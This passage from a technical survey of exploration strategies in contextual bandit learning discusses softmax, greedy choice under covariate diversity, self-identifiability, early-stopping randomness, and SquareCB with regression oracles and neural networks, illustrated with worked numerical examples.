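where a larger η makes the choice greedier. The rule spends few trials on arms that look hopeless, but an arm can look hopeless after a single unlucky trial. As Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017), in *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right*, point out, softmax ignores how uncertain the averages are. An arm with an average of 0.4 gets the same probability after one trial as after 10,000.

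In the two-arm example with η = 10, a learner that has estimated both arms correctly still takes the safe arm in 27% of rounds, losing an average of 0.027 in reward per round. Reducing this loss over time requires raising η. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that even with perfect estimates, logarithmic regret requires η to grow at least as fast as $\ln(t\Delta^2)/\Delta$, where Δ is the gap between the arms. With Δ = 0.1, this expression is about 92 after a million rounds. At that setting, the learner chooses an arm with an average of 0 with probability of about $10^{-20}$, so it must have good estimates of both arms by then.

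If η rises too early, softmax can settle permanently on the worse arm, much as greedy choice does. Suppose $\eta_t=4\ln t$ and the one trial of the second arm has paid nothing. The probability of taking this arm in round $t$ is then less than $1/t^2$. From the third round on, these probabilities add up to less than 0.4, so the learner has at least a 60% chance of never trying the arm again. Expected regret is at least 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.024 per round. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that regret is linear on a problem of this kind for every schedule that exceeds $2\ln t$ from the start.

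They did find a schedule with logarithmic regret, which keeps η at 1 for a long initial period and then raises it abruptly. For two arms with a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, their formula makes this period about 120,000 rounds, during which the learner chooses almost uniformly. The designer also has to know the gap and the number of rounds in advance. They concluded that ordinary softmax is no better than epsilon-greedy at keeping regret low. This does not contradict the customer-support team's advice, because the team's main complaint was about the quality of logged data, and softmax does concentrate its random picks on plausible answers.

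Softmax is equivalent to adding random noise to each arm's average reward and choosing the arm with the highest total, with the same amount of noise for every arm. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues fixed this by scaling the noise for arm $a$ by $1/\sqrt{n_a}$, where $n_a$ is its number of trials, so that rarely tried arms get more noise and are sometimes chosen. This version achieves regret of order $\sqrt{AT}\ln A$ without knowing the gaps. But it relies on a trial count as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, and in a contextual problem where hardly any context occurs twice, there is no such count for each prediction.

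A related algorithm, softmax policy gradient, adjusts the softmax scores directly after each reward instead of computing averages. Lattimore (2026) proved in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* that the algorithm's regret grows no faster than the square of $\ln T$ if the learning rate is small enough. The limit on the learning rate depends on the square of the smallest reward gap, so the designer again needs information that the learner is supposed to discover.

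### The wheel bandit

In the two-arm example, random exploration soon finds the better arm. Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, designed a contextual problem in which it can take very long. In their wheel bandit, each context is a point drawn uniformly from a disc of radius 1. A smaller circle of radius δ divides the disc into an inner region and an outer ring. There are five actions with the following mean rewards:

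| Context | Action 1 | Action that matches the quadrant | Other three actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside radius δ | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Outside radius δ | 1.2 | 50 | 1.0 |

Actions 2 to 5 each match one quadrant of the disc. The reward noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a single trial gives an action's mean reward in that context almost exactly, and the hard part is trying the right action in the right context.

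The outer ring contains a fraction $1-\delta^2$ of the contexts. At δ = 0.95 this is 9.75%. Riquelme and colleagues had every algorithm begin by taking each action three times regardless of context, which gives 12 trials of actions 2 to 5. Each of these pays the large reward only if the context falls in the ring and in the matching quadrant, which has a probability of 0.0975/4, or about 2.4%. The chance that all 12 miss is

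$$(1-0.0244)^{12}\approx 0.74.$$

In about 74% of runs, the learner has seen no reward above 1.2 and has good reason to believe that action 1 is always best. If it sticks with action 1, its regret is 48.8 in every ring context, or 4.76 per round on average. That is 20% higher than the regret from choosing uniformly at random, which is 3.96 per round.

With ε = 0.05, the learner does escape, but slowly. A random pick succeeds only if the context lies in the ring and the pick is the one right action out of five, so the chance of a success in each round is 0.05 × 0.0975 × 0.2, or about 1 in 1,000. Each success reveals the large reward in only one quadrant, and finding all four takes about 8,500 rounds on average with random picks alone. Even after the learner has learned everything, a constant ε lowers the average reward per round by 0.05 × 3.96, or about 0.2.

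The problem gets harder quickly as δ approaches 1. At δ = 0.99, 94% of runs produce no large reward in the forced trials, and random picks with ε = 0.05 find one only once every 5,000 rounds on average. An exploration rule that detected unfamiliar contexts could concentrate its trials in the outer region, whereas epsilon-greedy makes 98% of its random picks in the inner region.

### What neural networks add

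These calculations treat the estimates as plain averages. A neural network also predicts a reward for every action in every context, including combinations it has no data on. Riquelme and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers and one output per action. All the actions share the hidden layers, so training on action 1's rewards also changes the predictions for actions the learner has hardly tried.

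Researchers disagree about how neural networks predict far from their training data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) fits networks with ReLU units, which compute functions made of linear pieces, to $x^2$ between −3 and 3. Outside this range, the network extends its last linear piece. A line that continues the curve's slope from $x=3$ reaches 27 at $x=6$, where the true value is 36. The network's output does not show whether a prediction is backed by data.

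Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained image and text models on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs. With these high-dimensional inputs, the predictions usually drifted towards a constant, close to the best prediction that ignores the input. For a model trained with squared error, that best prediction is the average of the training targets. They attribute the drift to trained weights that respond weakly to unfamiliar inputs, so the signal fades as it passes through the layers and the network's constant terms determine the output.

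Predictions that drift towards the average where data are lacking are safer than ones that extrapolate linearly without limit, but they don't help a greedy learner explore. If the best action found so far has an above-average prediction, the learner will always choose it over an unfamiliar action with an average prediction. To explore, a greedy learner would need high predictions where data are lacking.

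Networks can also be slow to learn from a rare reward they have seen. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) showed that networks first learn the average target and only later how it depends on the input. They proved this for a class of deep linear networks and observed it in image classifiers. Suppose a wheel-bandit learner has taken action 2 a hundred times and received the large reward once, for an average reward of 1.49. A network that had learned only this average would predict 1.49 for action 2 everywhere, which is too high in the inner region and far too low in the matching part of the ring.

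With enough training the network could separate the two regions, but a bandit learner has to act in the meantime. Riquelme and colleagues typically trained their networks every 20 rounds on 20 random batches of 512 records. With 10,000 records stored, a particular record, such as the only large reward so far, has more than a one-in-three chance of being left out of a training session. A linear model with exact updates takes every record into account immediately. The researchers found that linear methods reacted quickly to extreme rewards, while networks could take some time.

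Rare clicks raise a similar problem, since most recorded rewards are zero. In *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 30 datasets with one common and one rare class. Accuracy reached at least 99% on the common class within three passes through the data, but usually fell to zero on the rare class before recovering. The networks eventually fitted the rare training examples too, but did worse on new ones. The effect was weak when the classes were well separated or the rare class still had many examples. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (2022) links the delay to gradient descent, because the common class contributes most of the gradient and the first steps can therefore make predictions for the rare class worse.

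Those experiments used fixed datasets, but a bandit learner that underrates a rare reward also stops collecting the data that would correct the mistake. Still, Riquelme and colleagues found that the randomness of gradient descent alone provided enough exploration in many of their problems, with the wheel bandit the clear exception.

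## The case for greedy choice

A greedy learner can settle on the wrong action for good, but deliberate exploration has drawbacks too. If a program picks a treatment it predicts to be worse, one patient takes the risk and later patients benefit. Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm*, argue that knowingly giving a patient such a treatment in a drug trial may be repugnant. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, note that an unsuitable advertisement may drive a customer away permanently, a loss that the reward for a single round does not include. Slivkins and colleagues add that exploration takes extra engineering work, and that a platform cannot impose it where users choose for themselves. For example, an online shop can't make customers try and review an unfamiliar product.

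If contexts vary enough, a greedy learner may collect data on every action without exploring deliberately, and so may avoid the drawbacks of exploration.

### Covariate diversity

Bastani and colleagues study a linear model in which a context vector $X$ describes the patient and each arm $i$ has its own weights $\beta_i$ and expected reward $X^\top\beta_i$. Contexts are independent draws from a fixed distribution. With two arms, a greedy learner picks arm 1 whenever $X^\top(\hat\beta_1-\hat\beta_2)>0$. The estimates thus divide the patients with a plane through the origin, and each arm gets data only from patients on its side.

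The covariate diversity condition says that, wherever this plane lies, the patients on each side still differ from one another in every direction. Formally, there must be a constant $\lambda_0>0$ such that for every vector $u$

$$\lambda_{\min}\Bigl(\mathbb E\bigl[XX^\top\,\mathbb 1\{X^\top u\ge 0\}\bigr]\Bigr)\ge\lambda_0.$$

The indicator $\mathbb 1\{\cdot\}$ keeps only the contexts on one side of the plane, and $\lambda_{\min}$, the smallest eigenvalue, measures how much data they provide in the least covered direction.

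Suppose there are two independent features, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. For any plane, at least one of the contexts $x$ and $-x$ lies on the chosen side, and both contribute the same matrix $xx^\top$. The expectation is therefore at least half of $\mathbb E[XX^\top]$. Since $\mathbb E[XX^\top]$ is the identity matrix, the condition holds with $\lambda_0=1/2$. Gaussian contexts centred on zero and cut off at some maximum length also satisfy the condition.

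The condition guarantees that each arm receives at least a fraction $\lambda_0/x_{\max}^2$ of the patients, where $x_{\max}$ is the length of the longest context vector. In the example, this fraction is a quarter. These patients' context vectors also vary in every direction, so the error in each arm's weights shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$, however wrong the early estimates were.

The learner then makes mistakes only on patients for whom the two arms differ by less than roughly this error. Bastani and colleagues assume that such near-ties are rare, in the sense that the share of patients with a gap below $\kappa$ is at most proportional to $\kappa$. In round $t$, the probability of a mistake and its cost are then both of order $1/\sqrt t$, so the expected regret of the round is of order $1/t$. Summing over rounds gives

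$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=O\!\left(\frac{d(\log d)^{3/2}}{\lambda_0^2}\,\log T\right)$$

for $d$ features. No algorithm can improve on the logarithmic rate in this setting. The rate is better than the $\sqrt T$ of the general linear theory because contexts are random and near-ties are rare. It does not show that greedy choice learns faster than upper confidence bounds.

The theorem covers only two arms. With three, an arm whose estimated weights lie midway between those of the other two never has the highest prediction, because its prediction is always the average of theirs. For more than two arms, Bastani and colleagues prove only that greedy choice achieves logarithmic regret with some probability, which is higher when there are fewer arms, less noise and more initial data.

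Covariate diversity also rules out an intercept, the constant term that most linear models include. With an intercept, the estimates can make arm 2 look better for every patient, and arm 1 then gets no more data. In the formula, the intercept adds a feature that always equals 1. If $u$ is $-1$ for that feature and 0 for the rest, then $X^\top u=-1$ for everyone and the matrix is zero. Without an intercept, an arm that is better for a patient with features $x$ is worse for one with features $-x$, so the model assumes that neither arm is better for every patient. This is a strong assumption in medicine, where a new drug may be better than the old one for every patient.

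### Greedy-First

A designer may not know whether the contexts are diverse enough, so Bastani and colleagues propose Greedy-First, which starts greedily and explores only if the data for some arm lack variety. After an initial $t_0$ rounds, it computes for each arm the matrix $\sum xx^\top$ over the contexts in which the learner chose that arm. If the smallest eigenvalue of any of these matrices falls below $\lambda_0t/4$, the algorithm switches permanently to a standard method with forced exploration. If $\lambda_0$ is unknown, the learner can estimate it from the first $t_0$ rounds.

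Greedy-First has logarithmic regret even without covariate diversity, under the usual assumptions of the method it switches to. With two arms and covariate diversity, it probably never explores. But it always switches when some arm is inferior for every patient, since a good learner should collect little data on such an arm. Bastani and colleagues consider the switch useful because it shows the designer which arm lacks data, and the designer can then decide whether to test that arm or drop it.

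The simulations compared the algorithms on 1,000 two-arm problems in each of several settings. When covariate diversity held, greedy choice did best and Greedy-First never switched. With an intercept added, Greedy-First switched in only 69 of the 1,000 runs, or 139 when the algorithms lacked correct prior information. Pure greedy choice still had linear regret on average, because the runs that got stuck kept losing reward. Greedy-First did best in the settings with an intercept because it avoided exploring in the many runs that did not need exploration.

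They also turned four medical datasets into bandit problems by giving the learner a reward of 1 for choosing the correct class and 0 otherwise. One of the datasets concerns the dose of warfarin, a blood thinner.

| Dataset | Features | Arms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | 14 | 2 | Greedy and Greedy-First did best |
| Eye Movement | 27 | 3 | Greedy and Greedy-First did best |
| Cardiotocography | 35 | 3 | Greedy got stuck; Greedy-First did best |
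| Warfarin | 93 | 3 | Greedy did best, followed by Greedy-First |

On the Cardiotocography data, a method that explored from the start came very close to Greedy-First, which suggests that nearly every run needed exploration.

The warfarin result is less favourable to greedy choice than its rank suggests. The greedy learner never gave any patient the high dose. Its regret stayed low because few patients needed that dose, but those who did always got the wrong treatment. Bastani and colleagues expect the exploring algorithms to overtake the greedy learner with more patients, and they note that greedy choice would do poorly if errors on high-dose patients counted more. There is therefore also an ethical argument against greedy choice, since a program that never tries an unpromising treatment may never discover which patients need it. Kannan and colleagues raise a similar concern about predictive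 policing, where a program learns about crime only in the areas where it sends officers.

### Small random changes to the contexts

Covariate diversity requires random contexts from a fixed distribution. Kannan and colleagues allow an adversary to choose the contexts after seeing everything the learner has done, but then add a little random noise to them. This approach, called smoothed analysis, is a way to test whether bad cases persist under small random changes. Spielman and Teng introduced it to explain why some algorithms with very slow worst cases run quickly in practice.

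In each round, the adversary picks a feature vector of length at most 1 for each of $k$ actions. Independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ then changes every coordinate. If all actions share the same weights, greedy choice needs no initial data and has regret of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{Td}}{\sigma^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors, with high probability.

The proof must account for a selection effect. The learner takes the action with the highest predicted reward, so the noise in the chosen vector tends to point in the direction of the estimated weights. Selection reduces the spread of the noise in that direction but does not eliminate it. Each observation still provides information of order $\sigma^2$ about every weight, up to logarithmic factors, so the estimates converge.

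If every action has its own weights, showing one action provides no information about the others, and noise in the contexts may not be enough to make a badly underrated action look best. Greedy choice then needs some initial observations of each action. How many it needs depends on $\sigma$, $d$, $k$ and the size of the weights, but not on the length of the run. With enough initial observations, regret is of order $\sqrt{Tkd}/\sigma^2$. Kannan and colleagues also construct fixed problems in which a learner with too few initial observations has a constant probability of linear regret, even with noise in the contexts.

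The guarantee weakens quickly as the noise shrinks. With ten features and a million rounds, the expression for shared weights is about 316,000 at $\sigma=0.1$ and about 1.3 million at $\sigma=0.05$, ignoring constants and logarithms. The second figure is more than one unit of regret per round. *Structured Linear Contextual Bandits*, a 2020 paper on the same kind of noise, reports sharper bounds for greedy choice when the weights have a known structure.

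### When greedy choice succeeds

These theorems give sufficient conditions for greedy choice to work, but it may also work when those conditions don't hold. Slivkins and colleagues give a condition that is both necessary and sufficient, assuming realizability and finitely many contexts, actions and functions in the candidate class $\mathcal F$.

Their condition concerns policies. A suboptimal policy $\pi$, which takes action $\pi(x)$ in context $x$, is self-identifiable if every candidate $f\in\mathcal F$ that satisfies

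$$f(x,\pi(x))=f^*(x,\pi(x))\quad\text{for all contexts }x$$

also makes $\pi$ suboptimal. In other words, knowing exactly what a bad policy earns is enough to tell that it is bad. A problem is self-identifiable if this holds for every suboptimal policy, which is the same as having no decoy.

A simple example has the property. Suppose a site shows one of two items, each of which is either a text with features $(1,0)$ or a video with features $(0,1)$. The types vary independently from round to round. The expected reward is linear in the features, and each of the two weights is one of $0, 0.1, 0.2, \ldots, 1$. In some rounds both items are texts, so the learner must show a text, and in others both are videos, so it must show a video. The learner therefore finds out both weights under any policy and can then tell whether the policy is optimal.

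Suppose that the first item is always a text, with features $(1,0)$ or $(0.5,0)$ depending on how well it suits the visitor, and the second is always a video with features $(0,1)$. The true weights are 0.4 for texts and 0.6 for videos, so the video is always better. A learner that always shows the text earns 0.4 or 0.2 on average, depending on the context. The weights 0.4 and 0.1 predict exactly these rewards but make the text the better choice in both contexts. These weights are a decoy that data on texts can never rule out, because the contexts vary only in the text feature and give no information about the value of videos.

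To see why the property is sufficient, suppose a greedy learner keeps following a suboptimal policy. Its estimates of the policy's reward in each context become more accurate. Because there are finitely many candidates, those that mispredict these rewards eventually fit the data worse than the truth, and least squares no longer selects them. The candidate it selects then predicts the policy's rewards correctly. By self-identifiability, the policy is suboptimal under that candidate, so the greedy learner stops following it.

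If the property fails, there is a decoy. If the initial trials happen to resemble the decoy's predictions, the learner can get stuck on the decoy's policy.

Slivkins and colleagues also prove that, when the property holds, almost any sensible algorithm has sublinear regret. The algorithm only has to avoid a policy once it has estimated that policy's rewards with high confidence and those rewards show the policy to be suboptimal. Every bad policy eventually meets this condition, so the algorithm can follow each one only a limited number of times. Epsilon-greedy with a constant ε does not qualify, since it keeps trying actions that have been shown to be bad.

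They conclude that greedy choice succeeds only because such problems are easy. This is a fair criticism of greedy choice as a general method, but it matters less to a designer who faces an easy problem and wants to avoid the drawbacks of exploration. In the first example, the designer can verify the property in advance, because it holds whatever the true weights are.

The result describes the very long run. Let $\Gamma$ be the smallest non-zero difference between the predictions of $f^*$ and another candidate. With 100 equally likely contexts, ten actions and $\Gamma=0.1$, the bound for a self-identifiable problem is about $10^{10}$ times the logarithm of the number of rounds, ignoring constants. If there is a decoy whose predictions also differ from those of other candidates by at least 0.1, the guaranteed probability of getting stuck is only about $10^{-200{,}000}$. Both bounds are loose,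 so we can't infer much from them about whether greedy choice will do well over a million visitors.

### Exploration from model fitting

Greedy choices can also vary because training a complicated model usually involves randomness, so two models trained on the same data may prefer different actions in the same context. Riquelme and colleagues saw this with gradient descent. *RIE-Greedy* (Li, de Queiroz Casanova and colleagues, 2025) traces a similar effect to early stopping, a standard safeguard against overfitting.

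The learner uses boosted trees, a model that adds small decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. It splits its data at random into a training set and a validation set, fits trees to the training set, and stops adding them when predictions on the validation set no longer improve. It then acts greedily on the resulting model. A different split may change when training stops and therefore which action looks best.

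With two arms and no context, Li and colleagues can calculate the effect. The initial model predicts the same reward for both arms, so the learner chooses between them at random. The next tree separates the arms, and the learner keeps it only if the same arm is ahead in both halves of the data. Let $\Delta>0$ be the difference between the arms' average rewards in all the data, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{tr}}$ the difference in the training half. With an even split, the two halves average to $\Delta$, so the learner keeps the tree exactly when

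$$0<\Delta_{\mathrm{tr}}<2\Delta.$$

Over random splits of a large dataset, $\Delta_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is approximately normal with mean $\Delta$ and the same standard deviation $s$ as the sampling error of $\Delta$ itself. The learner rejects the tree with probability $2(1-\Phi(\Delta/s))$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, and then picks the apparently worse arm half the time. It therefore takes that arm with probability

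$$1-\Phi(\Delta/s).$$

Thompson sampling chooses each arm with a probability equal to the posterior probability that the arm is actually better. Under a vague prior, if two arms have averages of 0.6 and 0.5 after 100 trials each, it chooses the arm with the lower average about 7.7% of the time. With the same averages after 1,000 trials each, it chooses that arm about three times in a million. In a simulation with success rates of 55% and 45%, greedy choice and Thompson sampling had almost identical regret.

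The match depends on having enough data. If an arm has failed in all four of its trials, its average is zero in both halves of every split. As long as the other arm has a success in each half, the learner always keeps the tree and drops the failed arm. Early stopping therefore does not protect against the initial bad luck that makes ordinary greedy choice fail.

For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues used about 200,000 records from an email campaign that offered customers incentives to extend their contracts. The data contained 50 offers and 113 customer features. The emails in the test were simulated, with a boosted-tree model fitted to the records setting the probability that each customer would accept each offer. Every run began with 1,000 random offers, after which the learner updated its model every 100 decisions.

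In a simplified version with only two customer features, greedy choice did poorly without early stopping and much better with it. Softmax and inverse gap weighting did better still after tuning. With all 113 features and stable preferences, every method performed about equally well, though greedy choice without early stopping was ahead at first. When preferences changed during the run, models with early stopping adapted faster, and adding deliberate exploration helped little or not at all.

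The test with stable preferences supports the argument from varied contexts more than the argument from fitting noise, because removing early stopping did no harm. The simulator also made the task easier for the learner, since both were boosted trees and the learner could represent the true rewards well. The initial random offers also reduced the risk of early lock-in.

### From linear models to neural networks

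None of the regret theorems for pure greedy choice covers a neural network that keeps training. Kannan and colleagues' theorems require linear rewards, and Bastani and colleagues' theorems extend only to generalised linear models such as logistic regression. The two-arm calculation for early stopping has no contexts, and Li and colleagues tested the idea only on trees, though they expect it to carry over to networks.

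A designer could freeze a network and apply the linear theory to the features from its last hidden layer. But if that layer uses ReLU units, covariate diversity fails, just as it does with an intercept. ReLU outputs are never negative, so taking $u=(-1,\dots,-1)$ leaves only contexts in which every feature is zero. Greedy choice may still work on such features, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

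The characterisation by Slivkins and colleagues allows non-linear functions, but only finitely many of them. Their extension to infinite classes is partial and covers only bandits without context. Networks with weights of limited precision technically form a finite class, but $\Gamma$ could be extremely small, and the proof assumes that training finds the exact least-squares fit. A network's flexibility also makes decoys easy to construct. If the reward function only has to be smooth, almost any policy that is worse than the best one in every context has a decoy. The decoy matches the true rewards of the actions that policy chooses and falls as fast as smoothness allows for all other actions.

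Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, prove a bound for any finite class of reward functions, but for a different objective. Their learner receives a penalty for departing from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{\eta\hat R(x,a)},$$

where $\hat R$ is the predicted reward and a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. They call this greedy sampling because it adds no bonus for uncertainty. It is nevertheless a form of softmax: with rewards between 0 and 1, every action keeps at least $e^{-\eta}$ times its reference probability. The best policy under this objective is random too, so the constant exploration that gives softmax linear regret in an ordinary bandit costs nothing here.

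For $N$ candidate functions and a failure probability of $\delta$, the regret is of order

$$\eta e^{2\eta}\,\log T\,\log(NT/\delta).$$

The factor $\eta e^{2\eta}$ is about 7 for $\eta=1$ and 4.9 billion for $\eta=10$, so the guarantee weakens rapidly as the rule approaches pure greedy choice. Wang and colleagues find that adding a bonus for uncertainty gives better bounds in that case. Large networks also weaken the guarantee, since $\log N$ alone is about 22 million for a network with a million 32-bit weights.

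## Exploring by gaps in predicted reward

The third approach randomises deliberately, using only the predicted rewards. Its proponents argue that a learner with an accurate reward predictor can explore well without estimating uncertainty. *Beyond UCB* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2020) introduced the main algorithm for this approach, SquareCB, and gave a regret bound that applies to any kind of model.

One argument for this view is that exploring where a model is uncertain can fail even when the learner knows exactly which functions fit its data. A later monograph by Foster and Rakhlin gives an example with two actions and $N$ possible contexts. The good action always gives a reward of 1/2 and the bad one always gives 0. The learner starts with $N+1$ candidate reward functions. One is the true function, and each of the others differs from it in a different single context, where the bad action yields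 1 and the good one yields 0. The first time a context appears, the data cannot rule out the alternative for that context. The bad action's upper confidence bound is therefore 1, so the learner takes it and loses 1/2. With a million contexts, it loses 500,000 in total. The average prediction of the remaining candidates would usually have been accurate, because only one of them is wrong about any given context.

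### Regression oracles

In this literature, an oracle is a subroutine that the analysis treats as a black box with a guarantee. An online regression oracle predicts the reward of the chosen action in each round, then receives the actual reward and updates its model. If $\hat y_t(x,a)$ is its prediction, the guarantee is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(\hat y_t(x_t,a_t)-f^*(x_t,a_t)\bigr)^2\le \mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T).$$

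It must hold for every sequence of contexts and actions, including actions that depend on the oracle's earlier predictions.

$\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)$ bounds the total squared error over the whole run. For example, predicting the average reward of a fair coin from its past tosses gives an expected squared error of $1/(4t)$ after $t$ tosses, which adds up to only about 3.6 over a million tosses. For a finite class of $N$ functions, the best oracles have a bound of order $\ln N$, and for linear models with $d$ features it is about $d\ln(T/d)$.

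The guarantee covers only the actions the learner takes. Predictions for all other actions can be arbitrarily wrong, so the exploration rule has to keep the learner from getting stuck, as a greedy learner can.

### SquareCB

SquareCB obtains a prediction $\hat y_a$ for each of the $K$ actions and finds the action $b$ with the highest one. It then chooses every other action with probability

$$p_a=\frac{1}{K+\gamma\,(\hat y_b-\hat y_a)},$$

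and gives the remaining probability to $b$. The difference $\hat y_b-\hat y_a$ is the predicted gap, and a larger $\gamma$ makes the choice greedier. Abe and Long introduced this rule, inverse gap weighting, for linear models in 1999. Foster and Rakhlin found that it works for general models when combined with an online regression oracle.

With three actions and $\gamma=20$, two non-greedy actions with predicted gaps of 0.1 and 0.5 have probabilities $1/(3+2)=0.20$ and $1/(3+10)\approx0.08$, which leaves 0.72 for the greedy action. If the predictions are right, this exploration lowers expected reward by about 0.06 per round.

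Inverse gap weighting keeps testing actions with low predicted rewards, though rarely, because its probabilities fall much more slowly as the gap grows than they do under softmax. With $\gamma=2{,}000$, the same two actions have probabilities of about 0.5% and 0.1%. A softmax rule that gives the first action 0.5% would choose the second about three times in a trillion rounds.

### From prediction error to regret

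Consider a single round, and write $f_a$ for the true expected reward of action $a$ and $a^*$ for the best action. Foster and Rakhlin proved that for any predictions and any true rewards between 0 and 1,

$$f_{a^*}-\sum_a p_a f_a\;\le\;\frac{2K}{\gamma}+\frac{\gamma}{4}\sum_a p_a\,(\hat y_a-f_a)^2 .$$

The left side is the expected regret of the round. The sum on the right is the expected squared error on the action that the learner takes, which is the quantity the oracle keeps small. To see why the inequality holds, split the regret into three parts:

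$$\sum_a p_a(\hat y_b-\hat y_a)\;+\;\sum_a p_a(\hat y_a-f_a)\;+\;(f_{a^*}-\hat y_b).$$

The first part is the reward lost by exploring if the predictions are right. Each action other than $b$ contributes its gap divided by $K+\gamma\cdot\text{gap}$, which is less than $1/\gamma$, so the total is below $(K-1)/\gamma$. The second part, the loss from overrating the chosen actions, is at most $1/\gamma$ plus the squared-error term for actions other than $a^*$.

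The third part is the loss from underrating the best action. Suppose its prediction is too low by $e$ and its predicted gap is $g$, so that this part equals $e-g$. The learner takes the action with probability $p=1/(K+\gamma g)$, and therefore $1/(\gamma p)=K/\gamma+g$. Since $e\le\frac{\gamma}{4}pe^2+\frac{1}{\gamma p}$ for any $e$,

$$e-g\;\le\;\frac{K}{\gamma}+\frac{\gamma}{4}\,p\,e^2 .$$

The gap $g$ cancels because an action with a larger predicted gap gets fewer trials, but its prediction also has to be further off before neglecting it loses any reward. If the greedy action is the best, its probability is at least $1/K$ and the same bound holds.

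In the example with three actions, suppose the action with a predicted gap of 0.5 is actually 0.2 better than the greedy action, so its predicted reward is 0.7 too low. The learner takes this action in about 7.7% of rounds, so the expected squared error is at least $0.077\times0.49\approx0.038$ per round. If the oracle's total squared error is limited to 10, this mistake can persist for only about 265 rounds.

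Adding up the inequality over all rounds gives a term of order $KT/\gamma$ and another of order $\gamma\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)$. Setting $\gamma$ to about $\sqrt{KT/\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)}$ balances them, and

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=O\Bigl(\sqrt{K\,T\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)}\Bigr)$$

with high probability. In the example where upper confidence bounds lose 500,000 in a million rounds, this expression is about 5,300, ignoring constants. The corresponding figure for epsilon-greedy with the same oracle is about 30,000, because its guarantee grows like $T^{2/3}$.

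The constants in the regret bound are fairly large. For ten actions, 20 features and a million rounds, the full bound for a linear model is about 235,000 at 95% confidence, or 0.23 per round. The bound is more useful for showing how regret grows than for predicting how large it will be.

SquareCB also has a guarantee when realizability holds only approximately. If the best function in the class is off by at most $\epsilon$, the extra regret is of order $\epsilon\sqrt K$ per round, provided the designer lowers $\gamma$ accordingly. Because the analysis does not depend on the model's internal structure, researchers can reuse the algorithm as a component. *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (2026), for example, extends it to problems with constraints.

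The designer still needs a rough estimate of the predictor's error, since the right $\gamma$ depends on $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)$. But that estimate is one number for the whole run, whereas an upper confidence bound requires a separate width for every action in every context.

### Fitting the model less often

SquareCB updates its model after every round, while many companies periodically retrain a network on stored data. Foster and Rakhlin left open whether such offline regression was enough for optimal regret. In *Bypassing the Monster* (2020), Simchi-Levi and Xu showed that it was, with an algorithm called FALCON, which divides the run into epochs, each about twice as long as the one before. At the start of each epoch, the learner fits a model to the previous epoch's data and uses it for inverse gap weighting until the epoch ends. The parameter $\gamma$ rises from one epoch to the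 next.

A million rounds require only about 20 fits, and even fewer if the designer knows the length of the run in advance. The regret bound has the same form as SquareCB's, but it assumes that contexts are independent draws from a fixed distribution, while SquareCB's allows any sequence of contexts. That assumption is doubtful for a news site, where visitors and topics change during the day.

### Neural networks as the predictor

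With a neural network, the difficulty is proving that the predictions are accurate, rather than estimating their uncertainty. An error bound that grows with the number of weights is useless when the network has more weights than there are rounds. Earlier results for wide networks trained by online gradient descent bound the total squared error at order $\sqrt T$, which gives SquareCB a regret bound of order $\sqrt K\,T^{3/4}$. Foster and Rakhlin showed that $T^{3/4}$ is the best possible rate for a general class of networks with bounded weight norms.

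Deb, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression*, derive a better regret rate under different assumptions. Their NeuSquareCB applies the SquareCB rule to a network's predictions. After each round it takes one gradient step and, if necessary, moves the weights back to within a fixed distance of their starting values. They derive a bound of order $\log T$ on the total squared error, and from it a regret bound of order $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors.

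A second algorithm, NeuFastCB, uses losses between 0 and 1 instead of rewards and trains the network with a logarithmic loss. It divides each predicted gap by the predicted loss of the best action. With three actions and $\gamma=20$, an action with a gap of 0.1 is chosen with probability 0.14 if the best action's predicted loss is 0.5, but only 0.005 if that loss is 0.01. The regret bound is of order $\sqrt{KL^*}+K$, where $L^*$ is the total loss of the best policy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is about 330 for ten actions, a million rounds and a best policy that fails 1% of the time, compared with about 3,200 for $\sqrt{KT}$.

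These bounds rest on strong assumptions. The neural tangent kernel measures the similarity of two inputs by the network's gradients at them, and its matrix over the contexts must be positive definite, which rules out repeated contexts. The width of the layers must also grow with at least the fourth power of the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, a thousand rounds would require layers a trillion units wide, whereas the networks in the experiments had 100 hidden units.

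The proof also appears to work only for nearly deterministic rewards, which clicks are not. Deb and colleagues bound the total squared difference between the predictions and the observed rewards by order $\log T$. But if a reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, any prediction made in advance has an expected squared error of at least 0.25, so the total grows in proportion to $T$.

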